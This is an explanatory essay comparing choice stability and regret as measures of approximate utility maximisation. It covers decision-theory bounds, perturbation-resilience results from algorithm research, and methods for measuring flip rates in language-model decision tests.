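# Judging Approximate Utility Maximisers by Stable Choices or by Utility Lost

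## Two ways to say that an agent almost maximises utility

A utility maximiser is an agent (a person, a firm, a computer program) that always picks the action with the highest expected utility. No actual agent always does this, so economists, philosophers and AI researchers often speak of agents that maximise utility approximately. This can mean either that small disturbances don't change the agent's choices or that the agent loses little utility through its choices. Two agents can rank in opposite orders under these two meanings.

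### The terms, on a drive to work

A *utility function* gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent ranks higher. Suppose a driver has to get across an estuary every morning and cares only about travel time, so the utility of a trip can be minus the number of minutes it takes. The driver can use a bridge, a tunnel or the coast road around the estuary. The bridge takes 20 minutes on nine mornings in ten and 40 minutes when it jams. The tunnel always takes 22.5 minutes and the coast road always takes 35.

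The *value* of an action is its expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. The bridge has a value of 0.9 × (−20) + 0.1 × (−40) = −22, the tunnel −22.5 and the coast road −35. The bridge is best, and the *action gap*, the difference in value between the best and the second-best action, is half a minute. A *policy* is a rule for what the agent does in each situation, such as "bridge on dry mornings, tunnel in the rain". The value of a policy is the expected utility of following it.

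Now suppose a garbled traffic report leads the driver to put the chance of a jam on the bridge at 13 per cent. The true chance is still 10 per cent, but the driver now expects the bridge to take 22.6 minutes and takes the tunnel instead. The garbled report is a *perturbation*, a small change to the agent's inputs, beliefs, utilities or computation that should not affect its choice. The switch to the tunnel is a *flip*, a change in the chosen action caused by a perturbation. *Choice stability* is the criterion by which an agent with fewer flips counts as closer to a maximiser.

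What did the flip cost? *Regret*, also called utility loss, is the value of the best available action or policy minus the value of the one chosen. In symbols, with V for value and a for the chosen action:

regret(a) = max V − V(a)

At the true odds, the tunnel has a regret of 0.5 minutes and the coast road has a regret of 13. An action or policy is *ε-optimal* if its regret is at most a stated tolerance ε (epsilon). If ε is one minute, the bridge and the tunnel are ε-optimal and the coast road is not. The *ε-optimal set* is the set of all ε-optimal policies.

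### Why "closer to a maximiser" needs a measure

Nearly every agent maximises some utility function, so asking only whether an agent does so is not enough. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes a creature that does nothing but twitch on the ground. A utility function can assign 1 to whatever the creature does in each situation and 0 to anything else, where a "situation" is the whole history of the world so far. The creature always maximises this function. A traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly back can also be maximising utility, since the traveller may have wanted a few days in Paris and then to be home.

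*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* sets out an argument that the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah built on this observation: any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising some utility function does not make a system goal-directed. The observation is also a problem for measurement, because if each agent is judged by a utility function tailored to its own behaviour, every agent has zero regret and none is closer to a maximiser than any other.

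Grace accepts the observation but disputes the conclusions people draw from it. Her example is an assistant program that signs its user up for a gym at $5 a week, upgrades to $7 to add morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 and cannot attend the classes that justified the upgrade. Some utility function could fit this sequence, such as one that values agreeing to things. But if the preferences actually at work inside the program are for the user to have money and a good membership, it has wasted money by its own standards, even if an outsider can rationalise the behaviour. So a measure of closeness has to start from a particular utility function, and there has to be a reason for choosing that one.

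People who forecast the behaviour of AI systems soon run into this problem. *What are we assuming about utility functions?* sets out the hypothesis that AI systems, as they improve well beyond human level, will increasingly behave as if they were maximising some utility function. A commenter under that post asks how anyone could tell such a system from one that does not fit the hypothesis, and considers ways to allow only "reasonable" functions. Allowing only simple functions would exclude human values, which are complex. Allowing only functions of the state of the world would leave out people's concern for whole histories, such as their wish to prevent past suffering if they could. Allowing only functions that a human could understand might exclude a good one held by an AI built on the values of an octopus.

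Economists who study consumers admit only utility functions that are continuous and that rise as the consumer gets more goods. With this restriction, some records of purchases fit no admissible function. *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* (2024) proves that, for this class of functions, no index of fit can be both continuous and accurate. An index is accurate if it gives a record a perfect score exactly when some admissible function explains it, and continuous if, roughly, a slight change in the record changes the score only slightly.

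### Six answers, and the one about noise

The LessWrong forum post *What do people mean when they say that something will become more...* asks what could make one agent a better utility maximiser than another. It lists six possible answers, labelled A1 to A6, most of which the poster finds unsatisfactory.

Under A1, a better maximiser can make the universe look more the way it wants, but this requires a non-circular definition of "wants". Under A2, the better maximiser has the simpler utility function. But if one person wants to maximise the value of their coins and another the total size of theirs, it hardly matters which goal is simpler. A3 measures how far the agent satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the four conditions under which an agent's preferences among gambles can be written as expected utility. The poster objects that four axioms do not allow for many degrees. A4 measures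 the real-world resources an agent loses by violating those axioms, and fails because one can redescribe any such loss as spending on something the agent preferred.

The poster takes A5, coherence over time, more seriously. Someone who prefers a red apple at odd hours and a green one at even hours will pay for a swap every hour, and will lose out to agents without the habit. A reply under the post supports this argument with *a simple toy coherence theorem*, which shows how to construct a value function that makes a policy optimal if the policy's choices reveal no inconsistent preferences. The theorem assumes a world without uncertainty, and its proof fails if the agent is unsure what state the world is in. The poster still thinks A5 is insufficient, because if a chess program's utility function may be a lookup table of the moves it prefers in each position, then Deep Blue, IBM's machine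 from the 1990s, is as good a maximiser as the far stronger modern program Stockfish.

That leaves A6, the degree to which the agent's implied preferences are robust to "arbitrary-seeming perturbations". The poster argues that this matters because every real agent perceives its surroundings and computes imperfectly. If an agent's preferences depend on extremely subtle differences, this noise will change them, and the agent is unlikely to get what it prefers under real-world constraints. The poster concludes that A5 and A6 belong together, and that people who speak of approximating a utility maximiser mean an agent whose preferences stay consistent over time and under small perturbations.

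A6 is about preferences, but a judge sees only choices. The obvious way to test A6 is by choice stability, which means perturbing the agent and counting how often its choice flips. This count leaves out how much each flip harms the agent. According to the argument from noise, an agent at the mercy of subtle changes will fail to fulfil its preferences, so a flip is a reason to worry only to the extent that it leaves the agent worse off. The driver who took the tunnel because of a garbled report was not robust to noise, but arrived only thirty seconds later on average.

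### Counting the loss instead

Under the rival criterion, an agent approximates a maximiser if its regret is at most ε, however often its choices change. Economists argued for this kind of measure long before the forum discussion. In *Goodness-of-Fit in Optimizing Models*, Varian (1990) complained that the usual statistical tests check whether behaviour departs detectably from exact optimisation. With enough data they will always find a departure, but that doesn't show whether the firm or consumer is nearly optimising or failing badly. He argued that exact optimisation was never a plausible hypothesis, and that nearly optimising behaviour is just as good for most purposes.

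His alternative is to report how much the agent loses by departing from maximisation. If a firm earned $100 from one production plan when another would have brought in $103 at the same prices, its residual is 3 per cent. A researcher can list these residuals, average them or take the largest. Varian also drew a case in which the model predicts a consumer's purchases badly but fits well when judged by utility, because the consumer is almost as well off as with the predicted purchases.

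The objection to A6, if we judge an agent by the utility it loses, is that counting flips means treating a change between two nearly equal options as a failure and giving it the same weight as a change that ruins the agent.

Two drivers, P and Q, show how much the two verdicts can differ. Each makes 100 trips and, without perturbation, would take the best route every time. Under perturbation, P switches routes on 30 trips, each time to one with an expected time 0.01 minutes longer. Q switches only once, but to a route that is 50 minutes slower.

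| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Flips in 100 choices | 30 | 1 |
| Cost of each flip (minutes) | 0.01 | 50 |
| Total regret (minutes) | 0.3 | 50 |
| Average regret per choice (minutes) | 0.003 | 0.5 |

Q is much closer to a maximiser by choice stability, with one flip against P's thirty. P is closer by regret, having lost 18 seconds in 100 trips while Q lost about 50 minutes. The totals would match only if each of P's flips lost about 1.67 minutes, which is 167 times the actual loss. Some existing agents are somewhat like Q. A commenter under the LessWrong question post mentions programs that play the board game Go at a superhuman level but misjudge cyclic patterns of stones. Their errors are confined to one narrow kind of position, but can be serious there.

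### What a judge must fix before starting

The utility function and its unit have to be specified before anything else. Experimental economists argued over this point in the case of first-price auctions, where bidders hand in sealed bids and the highest bidder wins and pays what they bid. In the laboratory, people persistently bid more than the theory predicts for risk-neutral bidders, and Cox, Smith and their co-workers took this as a sign of risk aversion. Harrison (1989), in *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions*, argued that the test should be how much expected payoff the bidders gave up, and that on this test the evidence was too weak to reject the simple models. The objection became known as the "flat maximum critique". *overbidding in first price private value* (2016) explains the name by how little expected payoff bidders lose when they stray from the predicted bid.

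Cox, Smith and Walker (1992), in a comment with the same title as Harrison's paper, replied that expected utility has no natural unit. If U represents an agent's preferences, so does α + βU for any number α and any positive β. Since β multiplies every loss, nobody can call a loss small without first choosing a scale. If the drivers' utilities are multiplied by 100, P's total regret rises from 0.3 to 30. P is still ahead of Q, but now fails a tolerance of 1 that it passed before. The objection is strongest when the judge is guessing at what goes on in someone's head. A judge who stipulates minutes or dollars has a unit, and only needs to argue that it is the right one.

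Cox and colleagues also objected to Harrison's use of medians to summarise the losses. A median bid has very little chance of winning the auction, so changing it hardly affects the expected payoff, and the median doesn't reflect a few large losses among many small ones. In one series of their experiments, subjects would have earned $48.42 on average by bidding as the risk-neutral theory prescribes, but they actually earned $22.48. Similarly, the median regret per trip is zero for both drivers, P and Q, even though Q lost 50 minutes. The total, average and maximum regret all reflect that loss.

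Regret also depends on which options are available. If a new crossing opens tomorrow and takes ten minutes, a driver who keeps using the bridge will then have a regret of 12, even though her behaviour hasn't changed. Varian warns of the same problem in company accounts. When a firm seems to have passed up profits that it earned some years later with a different plan, that plan may not have been feasible at the time, so the list of options should contain what the agent could actually have done.

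We must also specify the class of perturbations, including how large a change may be and which changes should make no difference. Another commenter under the question post points out that he sometimes wants food and sometimes does not, and that no restaurant exploits him by repeatedly selling him meals. Anyone who counted the time of day as a perturbation would record a flip at every mealtime. For the driver, static on the radio belongs in the class, but an accurate report of a traffic jam does not, since a good driver should respond to it.

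All of these settings depend on what the judgement is for. An employer who wants the driver at work on time should judge by regret and prefer P. A colleague who waits at the bridge for a lift is better served by Q, because P will leave them standing there on up to thirty mornings, even though P lost only 18 seconds. The auction dispute was also partly about what the judgement was for. Cox and colleagues were testing a theory of bids. Under standard theory, people maximise however flat the payoff is near its peak, so a bid in the wrong place counts against the theory even if it cost the bidder almost nothing. A judge concerned with safety needs a further standard, stated separately from the utility function.

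## Why the best choice can change while its value barely moves

Driver P switched routes thirty times but lost only 18 seconds, because an agent that misjudges its options slightly can only confuse options that are close in value. Its choice can therefore change often while its utility hardly falls. A few lines of algebra give the smallest error that can change the choice and a limit on the loss.

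### The most that a small error can cost

Suppose an agent misjudges the utility of every option by at most δ (delta), up or down, and takes the option that looks best. Let A be the option that really is best and B the one the agent takes. Write U for true utility and Û for the agent's estimate. B's true utility is at most δ below its estimate. B's estimate is at least as high as A's, or the agent would not have taken B. A's estimate is at most δ below A's true utility. Together:

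U(B) ≥ Û(B) − δ ≥ Û(A) − δ ≥ U(A) − 2δ

The agent therefore loses at most 2δ, for any number of options and any pattern of errors within the limit.

Suppose an agent has three options with utilities 10.00, 9.99 and 4, so the action gap is 0.01. If δ is 0.004, the best option looks worth at least 9.996 and the runner-up at most 9.994, so the agent's choice cannot change. If δ is 0.006, the best option may look worth 9.994 and the runner-up 9.996, in which case the agent takes the runner-up. The choice can change only once δ exceeds half the action gap, here 0.005, which is called the *stability radius*.

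The flip lowers the agent's utility by 0.01, and the loss stays that small for much larger errors. If δ is 1, the bound allows a loss of 2, but the agent won't choose the option worth 4, because that option can look worth at most 5 while the best option looks worth at least 9. The agent could choose the poor option only once δ reaches 3, when it and the best option can both look worth 7. The possible loss then jumps to 6, which equals 2δ. For δ between 0.005 and 3, a 600-fold range, the error can change the agent's choice, but the agent loses at most 0.01.

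If we remove the middle option, the stability radius rises from 0.005 to 3. The agent is now much safer by the standard of choice stability, but any flip would lose at least 6 units of utility, up from 0.01. The radius is always half the smallest loss a flip can cause, so the flips that take the least error to produce also lose the least utility.

The argument also works in reverse. If an agent overrates an option with a regret of at most 2δ by δ and underrates all the others by δ, that option will look at least as good as any other. So if ties can go either way, the options that errors of up to δ can lead an agent to choose are exactly those with a regret of at most 2δ. An agent whose choice has a regret of r therefore behaves like an exact maximiser of a utility function that differs from the true one by at most r/2 for each option.

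The choice depends only on differences between the options' estimated values, so an error that lowers every estimate equally doesn't change it. An error in one option's estimate can change the choice only if it is larger than the gap between the options. The garbled traffic report affected only the driver's estimate for the bridge, so it had to make the bridge look more than half a minute worse to change the choice. A reported 12 per cent chance of a jam would have made the bridge look only 0.4 minutes worse, and the driver would still have chosen it.

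In *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability*, Meng, Austin and Achim (2026) derive an average version of the bound for an agent that chooses between two actions on incomplete observations. The agent picks the wrong action only if its estimate of the difference in value between the two actions is off by at least the true difference. Its expected loss from estimation error is therefore at most the average size of that error.

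### What random error costs

The 2δ bound describes the worst case, in which the errors lower the best option and raise another. Random errors go the other way half the time. Suppose there are two options with a true gap of Δ, and the agent's estimate of the difference between them has a normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The agent chooses wrongly when the error outweighs the gap. This has probability Φ(−Δ/σ), where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. A wrong choice costs Δ, so

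expected loss = Δ × Φ(−Δ/σ)

The two factors pull in opposite directions. As the gap widens, each mistake costs more but mistakes become rarer.

| True gap Δ | Chance of the wrong choice | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01σ | 49.6% | 0.005σ |
| 0.1σ | 46.0% | 0.046σ |
| 0.5σ | 30.9% | 0.154σ |
| 0.75σ | 22.7% | 0.170σ |
| 1σ | 15.9% | 0.159σ |
| 2σ | 2.3% | 0.046σ |
| 3σ | 0.13% | 0.004σ |

To find the gap Δ that maximises expected loss, write t for Δ/σ and set the derivative of tΦ(−t) to zero. This gives Φ(−t) = tφ(t), where φ is the normal density, and the solution is t ≈ 0.75. The maximum expected loss is about 0.17σ, so moderate gaps lead to the largest losses. At a near-tie the agent chooses almost at random, but it loses little because the options are almost equally good.

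The expected loss is practically the same in the rows for 0.1σ and 2σ, although the agent chooses wrongly twenty times as often at 0.1σ. Anyone who measures flip rates on a mixture of decisions will mostly be counting near-ties.

Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2022), in *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret*, consider a case with a gap of 1σ. A planner must decide whether to give a treatment to a whole population. Its effect varies from person to person, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and going without it is worth zero. The planner sees one person's outcome and treats everybody if it is positive. If the outcome is negative, which has a 16 per cent chance of happening, nobody gets the treatment and the planner loses the full benefit of 1. The formula gives an expected loss of Φ(−1), or 0.159, and the average over their 10,000 simulated runs was 0.1587.

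Kitagawa and colleagues don't think average loss is enough to judge a rule by. Suppose a trial produces 100 successes, scored +1, and 99 failures, scored −1, with no treatment worth zero. The planner's rule is to treat everyone, but if one success had been a failure, the rule would be to treat no one. They take this sensitivity as a sign that the rule has a non-negligible chance of a large loss. They propose minimising the average of *squared* regret instead, which leads the planner to treat 54 per cent of the population on the original data and 46 per cent if the one outcome changes. In the single-observation case, their rule cuts the chance of losing more than 0.95 from 16 per cent to 1.4 per cent, but raises the average loss from 0.159 to 0.209.

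So the flip in the trial does not show that the planner loses much on average. With 199 outcomes of plus or minus one, the standard error of the mean is about 0.07. By the formula, the planner's expected loss is at most about 0.17 × 0.07, or 0.012 per person, whatever the true effect is. The argument for the fractional rule depends on an aversion to rare large losses. The rule also requires a choice that can be split, such as treating 54 per cent of a population, so a driver deciding whether to take the tunnel cannot use it.

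The ceiling of 0.17σ holds only for two options. With many options, the agent tends to pick whichever one it has overrated the most. Suppose the agent's estimate of each option has an independent normal error with standard deviation s, and the best option competes with a thousand others that are each worse by 2s. The most overrated of the thousand will typically look more than 3s better than it is, and the agent will choose an inferior option nearly nine times in ten. With only one competitor, also worse by 2s, it would choose wrongly about one time in thirteen. The 2δ bound is unaffected because it applies only when errors are bounded, and normal errors are not. Losses can also build up over a series of choices, so a tolerance for an agent that acts many times has to allow for this.

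### When a small loss does mean a similar choice

So far we have only distinguished the best option from the rest. But options can often be closer to or farther from each other, as with dam heights or thermostat settings. We can then ask whether an agent that loses little utility must have chosen an option close to the best one.

It must if utility falls away fast enough. Suppose that at a distance d from the best option, utility is lower by at least c·d², for some positive number c. This is a *growth condition*, since it makes the loss grow with distance. If the agent loses at most ε, then c·d² ≤ ε, so

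d ≤ √(ε/c)

The square root weakens the guarantee for small losses, so the judge has to cut the permitted loss to a quarter to be sure of halving the distance.

*Asymptotic Global Robustness in Bayesian Decision Theory* (Abraham and Cadre, 2004) uses a dam as an example. Each metre of height costs 10 units to build, and each metre of water above the top does 100 units of damage. If peak water levels follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 2 metres, a dam of height h has an expected cost of 10h + 200e^(−h/2). The best height is about 4.6 metres, at a cost of about 66 units. Building 10 centimetres too high wastes 0.025 units, half a metre wastes 0.58 and a full metre wastes 2.1. A dam that is d metres too high or too low, for d up to 1, loses at least 2d² units, so a dam that loses no more than 0.5 units must be within half a metre of the best height.

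Abraham and Cadre find the same square relationship when a decision-maker is unsure of the exact loss function. In one of their examples, a statistician estimates a quantity from normally distributed data, knowing only roughly how heavily to penalise estimates that are too high or too low. Each admissible penalty has its own best estimate. As data accumulate, the range of these best estimates shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the precision, while the regret from using the ordinary squared-error estimate shrinks in inverse proportion to the precision itself. A hundredfold increase in precision makes the range ten times narrower and the largest regret a hundred times smaller, so progress looks slower when judged by the choice than by the loss.

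The general theorems need two conditions on the loss functions. Roughly, each loss function must curve upwards at its best decision, with a curvature above some positive minimum shared by the whole class, and decisions a fixed distance or more from the best one must not come arbitrarily close to it in value. For each condition, a simple counterexample shows that the theorems can fail without it.

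The curvature condition fails when utility is flat around the best choice. Suppose someone is choosing when to set off on an empty road, and leaving d minutes from the ideal time loses 0.0001 × d² in utility. A loss of 0.01 then allows a departure ten minutes early or late. If all departure times within a certain hour are tied for best, no positive c makes the loss at least c × d², and an agent with zero regret might leave at any time in that hour.

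A boat approaching a rock shows the other failure. Passing 50 metres to the left has utility 10.00, passing 50 metres to the right has utility 9.99, and steering for the middle has utility 4. Utility falls steeply around each of the two good courses, so a small error will not move the boat a few metres off its line, but it can send the boat round the other side, 100 metres away, which lowers utility by only 0.01. The growth condition can cover both courses only if c is at most 0.01/100², or one millionth. With that value of c, a loss of 0.01 guarantees that the boat is within 100 metres of the best course, but not that it passes the rock on the left.

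### Perturbation resilience

Computer scientists who study algorithms have expressed both concerns as formal properties of a problem. A problem has the first property if its best solution stays the best despite errors in the data, and the second if every nearly best solution resembles the right one.

Bilu and Linial (2009), in *Are stable instances easy?*, introduced the property of stability under errors for a problem called Max-Cut. The input is a network of nodes joined by weighted links, and the task is to divide the nodes into two groups so that the links between the groups have the greatest total weight. Most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can solve every case in a reasonable time. Bilu and Linial argued that many of the hard cases are artificial, and that in practice people only care about networks where the best division is clear enough that measurement errors would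 not change it.

Their definition lets an adversary multiply each weight by any factor between 1 and γ (gamma), with a different factor for each link. The network is γ-stable if the original best division remains the only best division whatever the adversary does. Later authors call this property *perturbation resilience*. To test it, we don't have to try all the possible changes. For any rival division, the adversary's best move is to multiply by γ the links that the rival cuts and the best division does not. So the network is γ-stable exactly when, for every rival,

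weight cut only by the best division > γ × weight cut only by the rival

If these weights are 6 and 2 for the closest rival, the best division stays best for any factor below 3. Bilu and Linial point out that multiplying every weight in the network by a constant doesn't change the result of this test. The stability radius, however, depends on the unit of utility, so the objection that Cox and colleagues raised about small losses can also be raised against it.

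Some later work has reduced the resilience an algorithm needs to find the best solution quickly. For a network of n nodes, the required factor was at first of order n and later of order √n. *Bilu-Linial Stable Instances of Max Cut and Minimum Multiway Cut* (2013) lowers it to order √(log n) × log log n. For a million nodes, these are 1,000,000, 1,000 and about 10, each multiplied by some constant. In the related problem of sorting points into clusters around centres, Blum (2025), in *Machine Learning for Algorithm Design*, traces the factor from 3 to 1 + √2 and then to 2. Even a factor of 2 is demanding, because the best clustering must remain the best when any set of distances is doubled, and most measurement errors are far smaller.

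Balcan and Liang (2011), in *Clustering under Perturbation Resilience*, give a reason to favour choice stability: if small errors in the distances can drastically change the best clustering, the objective is probably not a meaningful one to optimise. This is persuasive for clustering, where the aim is to find groups that really exist and the score is only a means of finding them. The argument is much weaker when the agent's goal is utility itself. For example, a commuter whose best route changes from day to day between two almost equally fast roads has no reason to doubt that travel time matters.

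### Approximation stability

Balcan, Blum and Gupta (2013), in *Clustering under Approximation Stability*, distinguish the score that a clustering method minimises from its aim, a correct grouping. A biologist who wants to group proteins by function can measure how similar their sequences are, but not whether the grouping is correct. So the biologist minimises a score, such as the total distance from each protein to the centre of its group, and hopes that a low score means a correct grouping. Balcan and colleagues formalise this hope as *approximation stability*. For a factor c and a fraction q, a data set has this property if every clustering that scores at most c times the minimum puts less than a fraction q of the points in the wrong group, as judged by the unknown target clustering.

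The definition rules out large numbers of near-ties. Suppose there are 1,000 points at an average distance of 1 from their centres, so the minimum cost is 1,000. Let c be 1.1 and q be 5 per cent, and assume that the cheapest clustering is the target and that every group has at least 100 points. If 50 points each had a second-nearest centre less than 2 units farther away than their own, we could move all 50 to the wrong group and add less than 100 to the cost. The new clustering would be within 10 per cent of the minimum cost but have 5 per cent of its points misplaced, which the definition does not allow. So fewer than 50 points can be that close to a tie.

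The guarantee can fail if the approximation factor is even slightly larger. Balcan and colleagues prove that for any two factors, however close, some data sets have approximation stability at the smaller factor but also have a clustering within the larger factor that misplaces 49 per cent of the points. So even if all solutions within 10 per cent of the best are alike, a solution within 11 per cent may be very different.

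### Why the two demands differ

A problem can have perfect perturbation resilience and no useful approximation stability. Bilu and Linial's example joins two networks by a single link. Each network can be divided into two groups so that every link runs between the groups. The best division of the combined network cuts every link, so strengthening links can't make another division better, and the network is γ-stable for every γ. Now suppose that each original network has 100 nodes and 1,000 links, and that every link has weight 1. Swapping the two groups in one of the networks moves 100 of the 200 nodes to the other side, but the new division still cuts 2,000 of the 2,001 links, a loss of 0.05 per cent.

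Bilu and Linial thought that a definition of stability should exclude this network, and they suggested further conditions. One requires a loss of at least k for each node that changes sides, so at most ε/k nodes can move when the loss is ε. This is a growth condition that uses distance instead of distance squared. In the joined network k is at most 0.01, so the condition guarantees very little.

Clusters can also have approximation stability without perturbation resilience. For example, one stray point might lie almost exactly halfway between two well-separated clusters. A tiny error in a distance can then move that point to the other cluster, which changes the best clustering. But if every other point is far from a tie, all the near-optimal clusterings agree on nearly every point.

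Balcan and Liang study a relaxed form of resilience that allows a small fraction of the points to change clusters when the distances change, so the stray point would not violate it. Approximation stability implies this relaxed form if the objective is a sum of distances and the target clustering minimises it. The proof resembles the one for the 2δ bound. Suppose an adversary stretches distances by factors of up to c, and consider the clustering that is optimal afterwards. Its sum at the original distances is no larger than its sum at the stretched distances. That sum is no larger than the old optimal clustering's sum at the stretched distances, which is at most c times the original minimum. The new clustering is therefore within a factor c of the minimum on the original data, so by approximation stability it is close to the target.

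The reverse implication fails because an adversary who can only multiply the weights cannot make every near-optimal solution the best one. In the joined network, multiplying weights cannot give the rival division a link that the best division lacks. An adversary who could misstate each division's total by a little more than half a link could make the rival look best.

When errors can add to or subtract from any option's utility, the two demands come together. The options that errors of up to δ can make an agent choose are the options with a regret of at most 2δ, so requiring the agent's choice to stay similar under all such errors is the same as requiring all 2δ-optimal options to be similar. Balcan and Braverman (2010), in *Nash Equilibria in Perturbation Resilient Games*, prove a counterpart for games between two players. They change each payoff by at most some amount and ask whether every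 equilibrium of the altered game lies near an equilibrium of the original. They show that this happens exactly when every approximate equilibrium of the original game, with a tolerance of twice that amount, lies near an exact one. (Their approximate equilibria are of a strict kind, in which the players use only strategies within the tolerance of their best reply.)

A test of choice stability therefore covers every near-optimal option only if each one looks best under some perturbation in the test. A tester who perturbs an agent in only a few ways may never see it take an option that it would take under another perturbation of the same size. Blum (2011) concludes in *Why Do We Want a Good Ratio Anyway?* that where approximation stability fails, someone who judges by score should ask what else a solution needs besides a nearly optimal score.

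## Testing whether an agent's choices stay fixed

To measure choice stability, a tester gives an agent the same decision many times, changing only details that should not matter, and counts how often the choice changes. Recent tests are mostly of language models, because a tester can ask a model the same question thousands of times without its earlier answers affecting later ones.

### Running the test

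Suppose a program advises the driver at the estuary. The tester asks it to choose between the bridge, the tunnel and the coast road. The tester also lists changes to the question that leave the problem the same, such as putting the roads in a different order or writing "twenty minutes" for "20 minutes". Many programs choose partly at random, so the tester first asks the original question several times. The tester then asks the changed versions and notes which road the program picks each time.

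The tester has to record which option the agent chose, not the letter beside it. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) gives an example from a test of social bias, in which Laya, a decision model that scores a list of options instead of writing text, had to choose between "poor people" and "rich people". Laya chose option A with a probability of 0.83 when A was "poor people" and 0.84 when A was "rich people". A tester who recorded only the letters would think Laya's choice was stable, although its answer had reversed.

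The *flip rate* is the share of decisions in which the choice changes, but researchers count changes in different ways. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) compares the answers under two orders of the options. *Maya a1* (2026) uses more orders and counts a question as flipped if any of them changes the answer, which gives higher rates. Suppose the program chooses at random, picking the bridge nine times in ten and the tunnel otherwise. Two answers will differ 18 per cent of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), but five answers will include a disagreement 41 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9⁵ − 0.1⁵). So the tester should ask the unchanged question as many times as the changed ones. Otherwise, disagreements that arise from asking more times will look like an effect of the changes.

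*Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (2026) makes this comparison for a decision model answering multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge. On the cybersecurity questions, the model's answers differed 9.2 per cent of the time across four identical requests and 37.4 per cent of the time across four different orders of the options, so the order accounts for about 28 percentage points. On the biology questions, the two rates were 2.4 and 10.6 per cent. The first option was always labelled A, so the model might have been favouring either the first position or the letter. Two further runs separated these effects and showed that position mattered more.

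A tester can also use the rate at which paraphrasing flips an agent's choices as the baseline. *Framing Matters* (2026) compares paraphrases, which keep the framing of a decision, with versions that change it. Describing the decision in value-laden terms raised the flip rate 21 points above the paraphrase rate. Describing it more vividly produced no more flips than paraphrasing did, so a tester without the baseline would have blamed vividness for flips that paraphrasing alone would cause.

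Averages over all the questions can hide instability. In *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026), a Llama model had a flip rate of 54.7 per cent on one version of a test and 53.3 per cent on a version that involved reasoning, so its individual answers changed almost as often on the second. But a measure of how unevenly the model did across answer positions fell from 5.56 to 0.81, so on the second version its leanings towards different positions on different questions must have largely cancelled out.

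The tester should therefore report flip rates separately for different situations. In *Maya a1*, for example, Laya flipped on 19.7 per cent of the English questions and 36.4 per cent of those in other languages, where it was close to guessing. The overall rate depends on how many questions of each kind the tester included.

### Which changes belong in the test

A flipped choice counts against an agent only if the change that caused it should have made no difference. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, call a model *stable* if small changes, such as to the order of the options or the phrasing of the prompt, don't affect its choices. They call it *consistent* if it also behaves the same way after larger changes, such as when the stakes rise or the payoff goes to somebody else. They want models to be stable, but accept that consistency may be undesirable,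 since different attitudes to risk may suit different contexts.

One of their experiments shows what would go wrong if a tester mixed the two up. Nine models chose between a gamble and a sure amount, with the payoff going to the model itself, a person or another AI. Five of the models treated these recipients differently, and all five were at least as cautious for a person as for themselves or another AI. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 would give up a gamble worth ten tokens on average for a sure amount that was 1.82 tokens lower when the payoff went to a person than when it went to Kimi. People tend to be risk-averse, so this may be good judgement. A tester who counted it as a flip would mark Kimi down and give full marks to the four models that ignored the recipient.

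Some changes are harder to classify. In a scenario about agricultural policy, Mikaelson and colleagues found that most of the instability came from adding a sentence of the form "your goal is to maximize X". But a user who adds that sentence is stating an aim, and a good adviser should act on it.

A tester can make the opposite mistake by trying only changes that the agent handles easily. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026), misspellings left the four models' average consistency score above 0.9, but changing the order of the options lowered it to 0.41. Someone who tried only misspellings would think the models were steady.

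### Three tests of language models

Mikaelson and colleagues tested stability with a single decision, in which the model chose between a 50 per cent chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount that ranged from 5 to 15 tokens. They offered each sure amount 50 times and estimated the model's *certainty equivalent*, the sure amount at which it is indifferent between the two options. For a risk-neutral agent, this is the gamble's expected value of 10 tokens. But the sure amounts go up in whole tokens, so a model that prefers the gamble to 9 tokens and prefers 10 tokens to the gamble gets an estimate of about 9.5.

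They report two measures. *Sampling stability* is the standard deviation of the certainty equivalent when the prompt stays the same. *Perturbation stability* is the largest difference between the certainty equivalents estimated from different versions of the prompt. Despite their names, both measure spread, so a lower figure means a steadier model.

Among fifteen OpenAI models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, both spreads mostly shrank with each generation, and larger models were steadier than smaller ones. The smaller models had some reversals around GPT-5.4, which the researchers could not explain. They then tested four current models from different companies, with these results in tokens:

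| Model | Same prompt repeated | Order of options | Sure amounts shown together or separately | Format of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.312 | 0.950 | 1.459 | 0.431 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.002 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.030 | 0 | 0 | 0.185 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.034 | 0 | 0 | 0.022 |

These figures make Claude Opus 5 the least stable of the four by the paper's own definitions, although the text describes it as substantially more stable than the others.

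The OpenAI models also became less risk-averse as they became steadier. The certainty equivalent of the full-size models rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models calculate the expected payoff, which is the same however the question is worded. In support of this, the older models were closer to risk neutrality when they saw all the sure amounts together or wrote out their reasoning, both of which make the calculation easier.

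An agent whose choices are stable on one gamble may not have the same attitude to risk on others. GPT-5.6 Sol's choices hardly changed in the stability tests, but in another experiment the researchers raised the expected value of a gamble from $10 to $10 million. The model was risk-neutral at $10, but at $10 million it would accept a guaranteed amount about 8 per cent below the expected value to avoid the risk.

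Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, found a sharper contrast between situations. They gave each of 30 models 960 investment prompts offering a choice between $20,000 in six months and $100,000 to $500,000 in ten years. When the prompt gave no deadline, Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, picked the same option when the order of the two was swapped. When the prompt gave a deadline of one to five years, the model picked the ten-year option 47 to 53 per cent of the time, even though only the six-month option could pay out in time.

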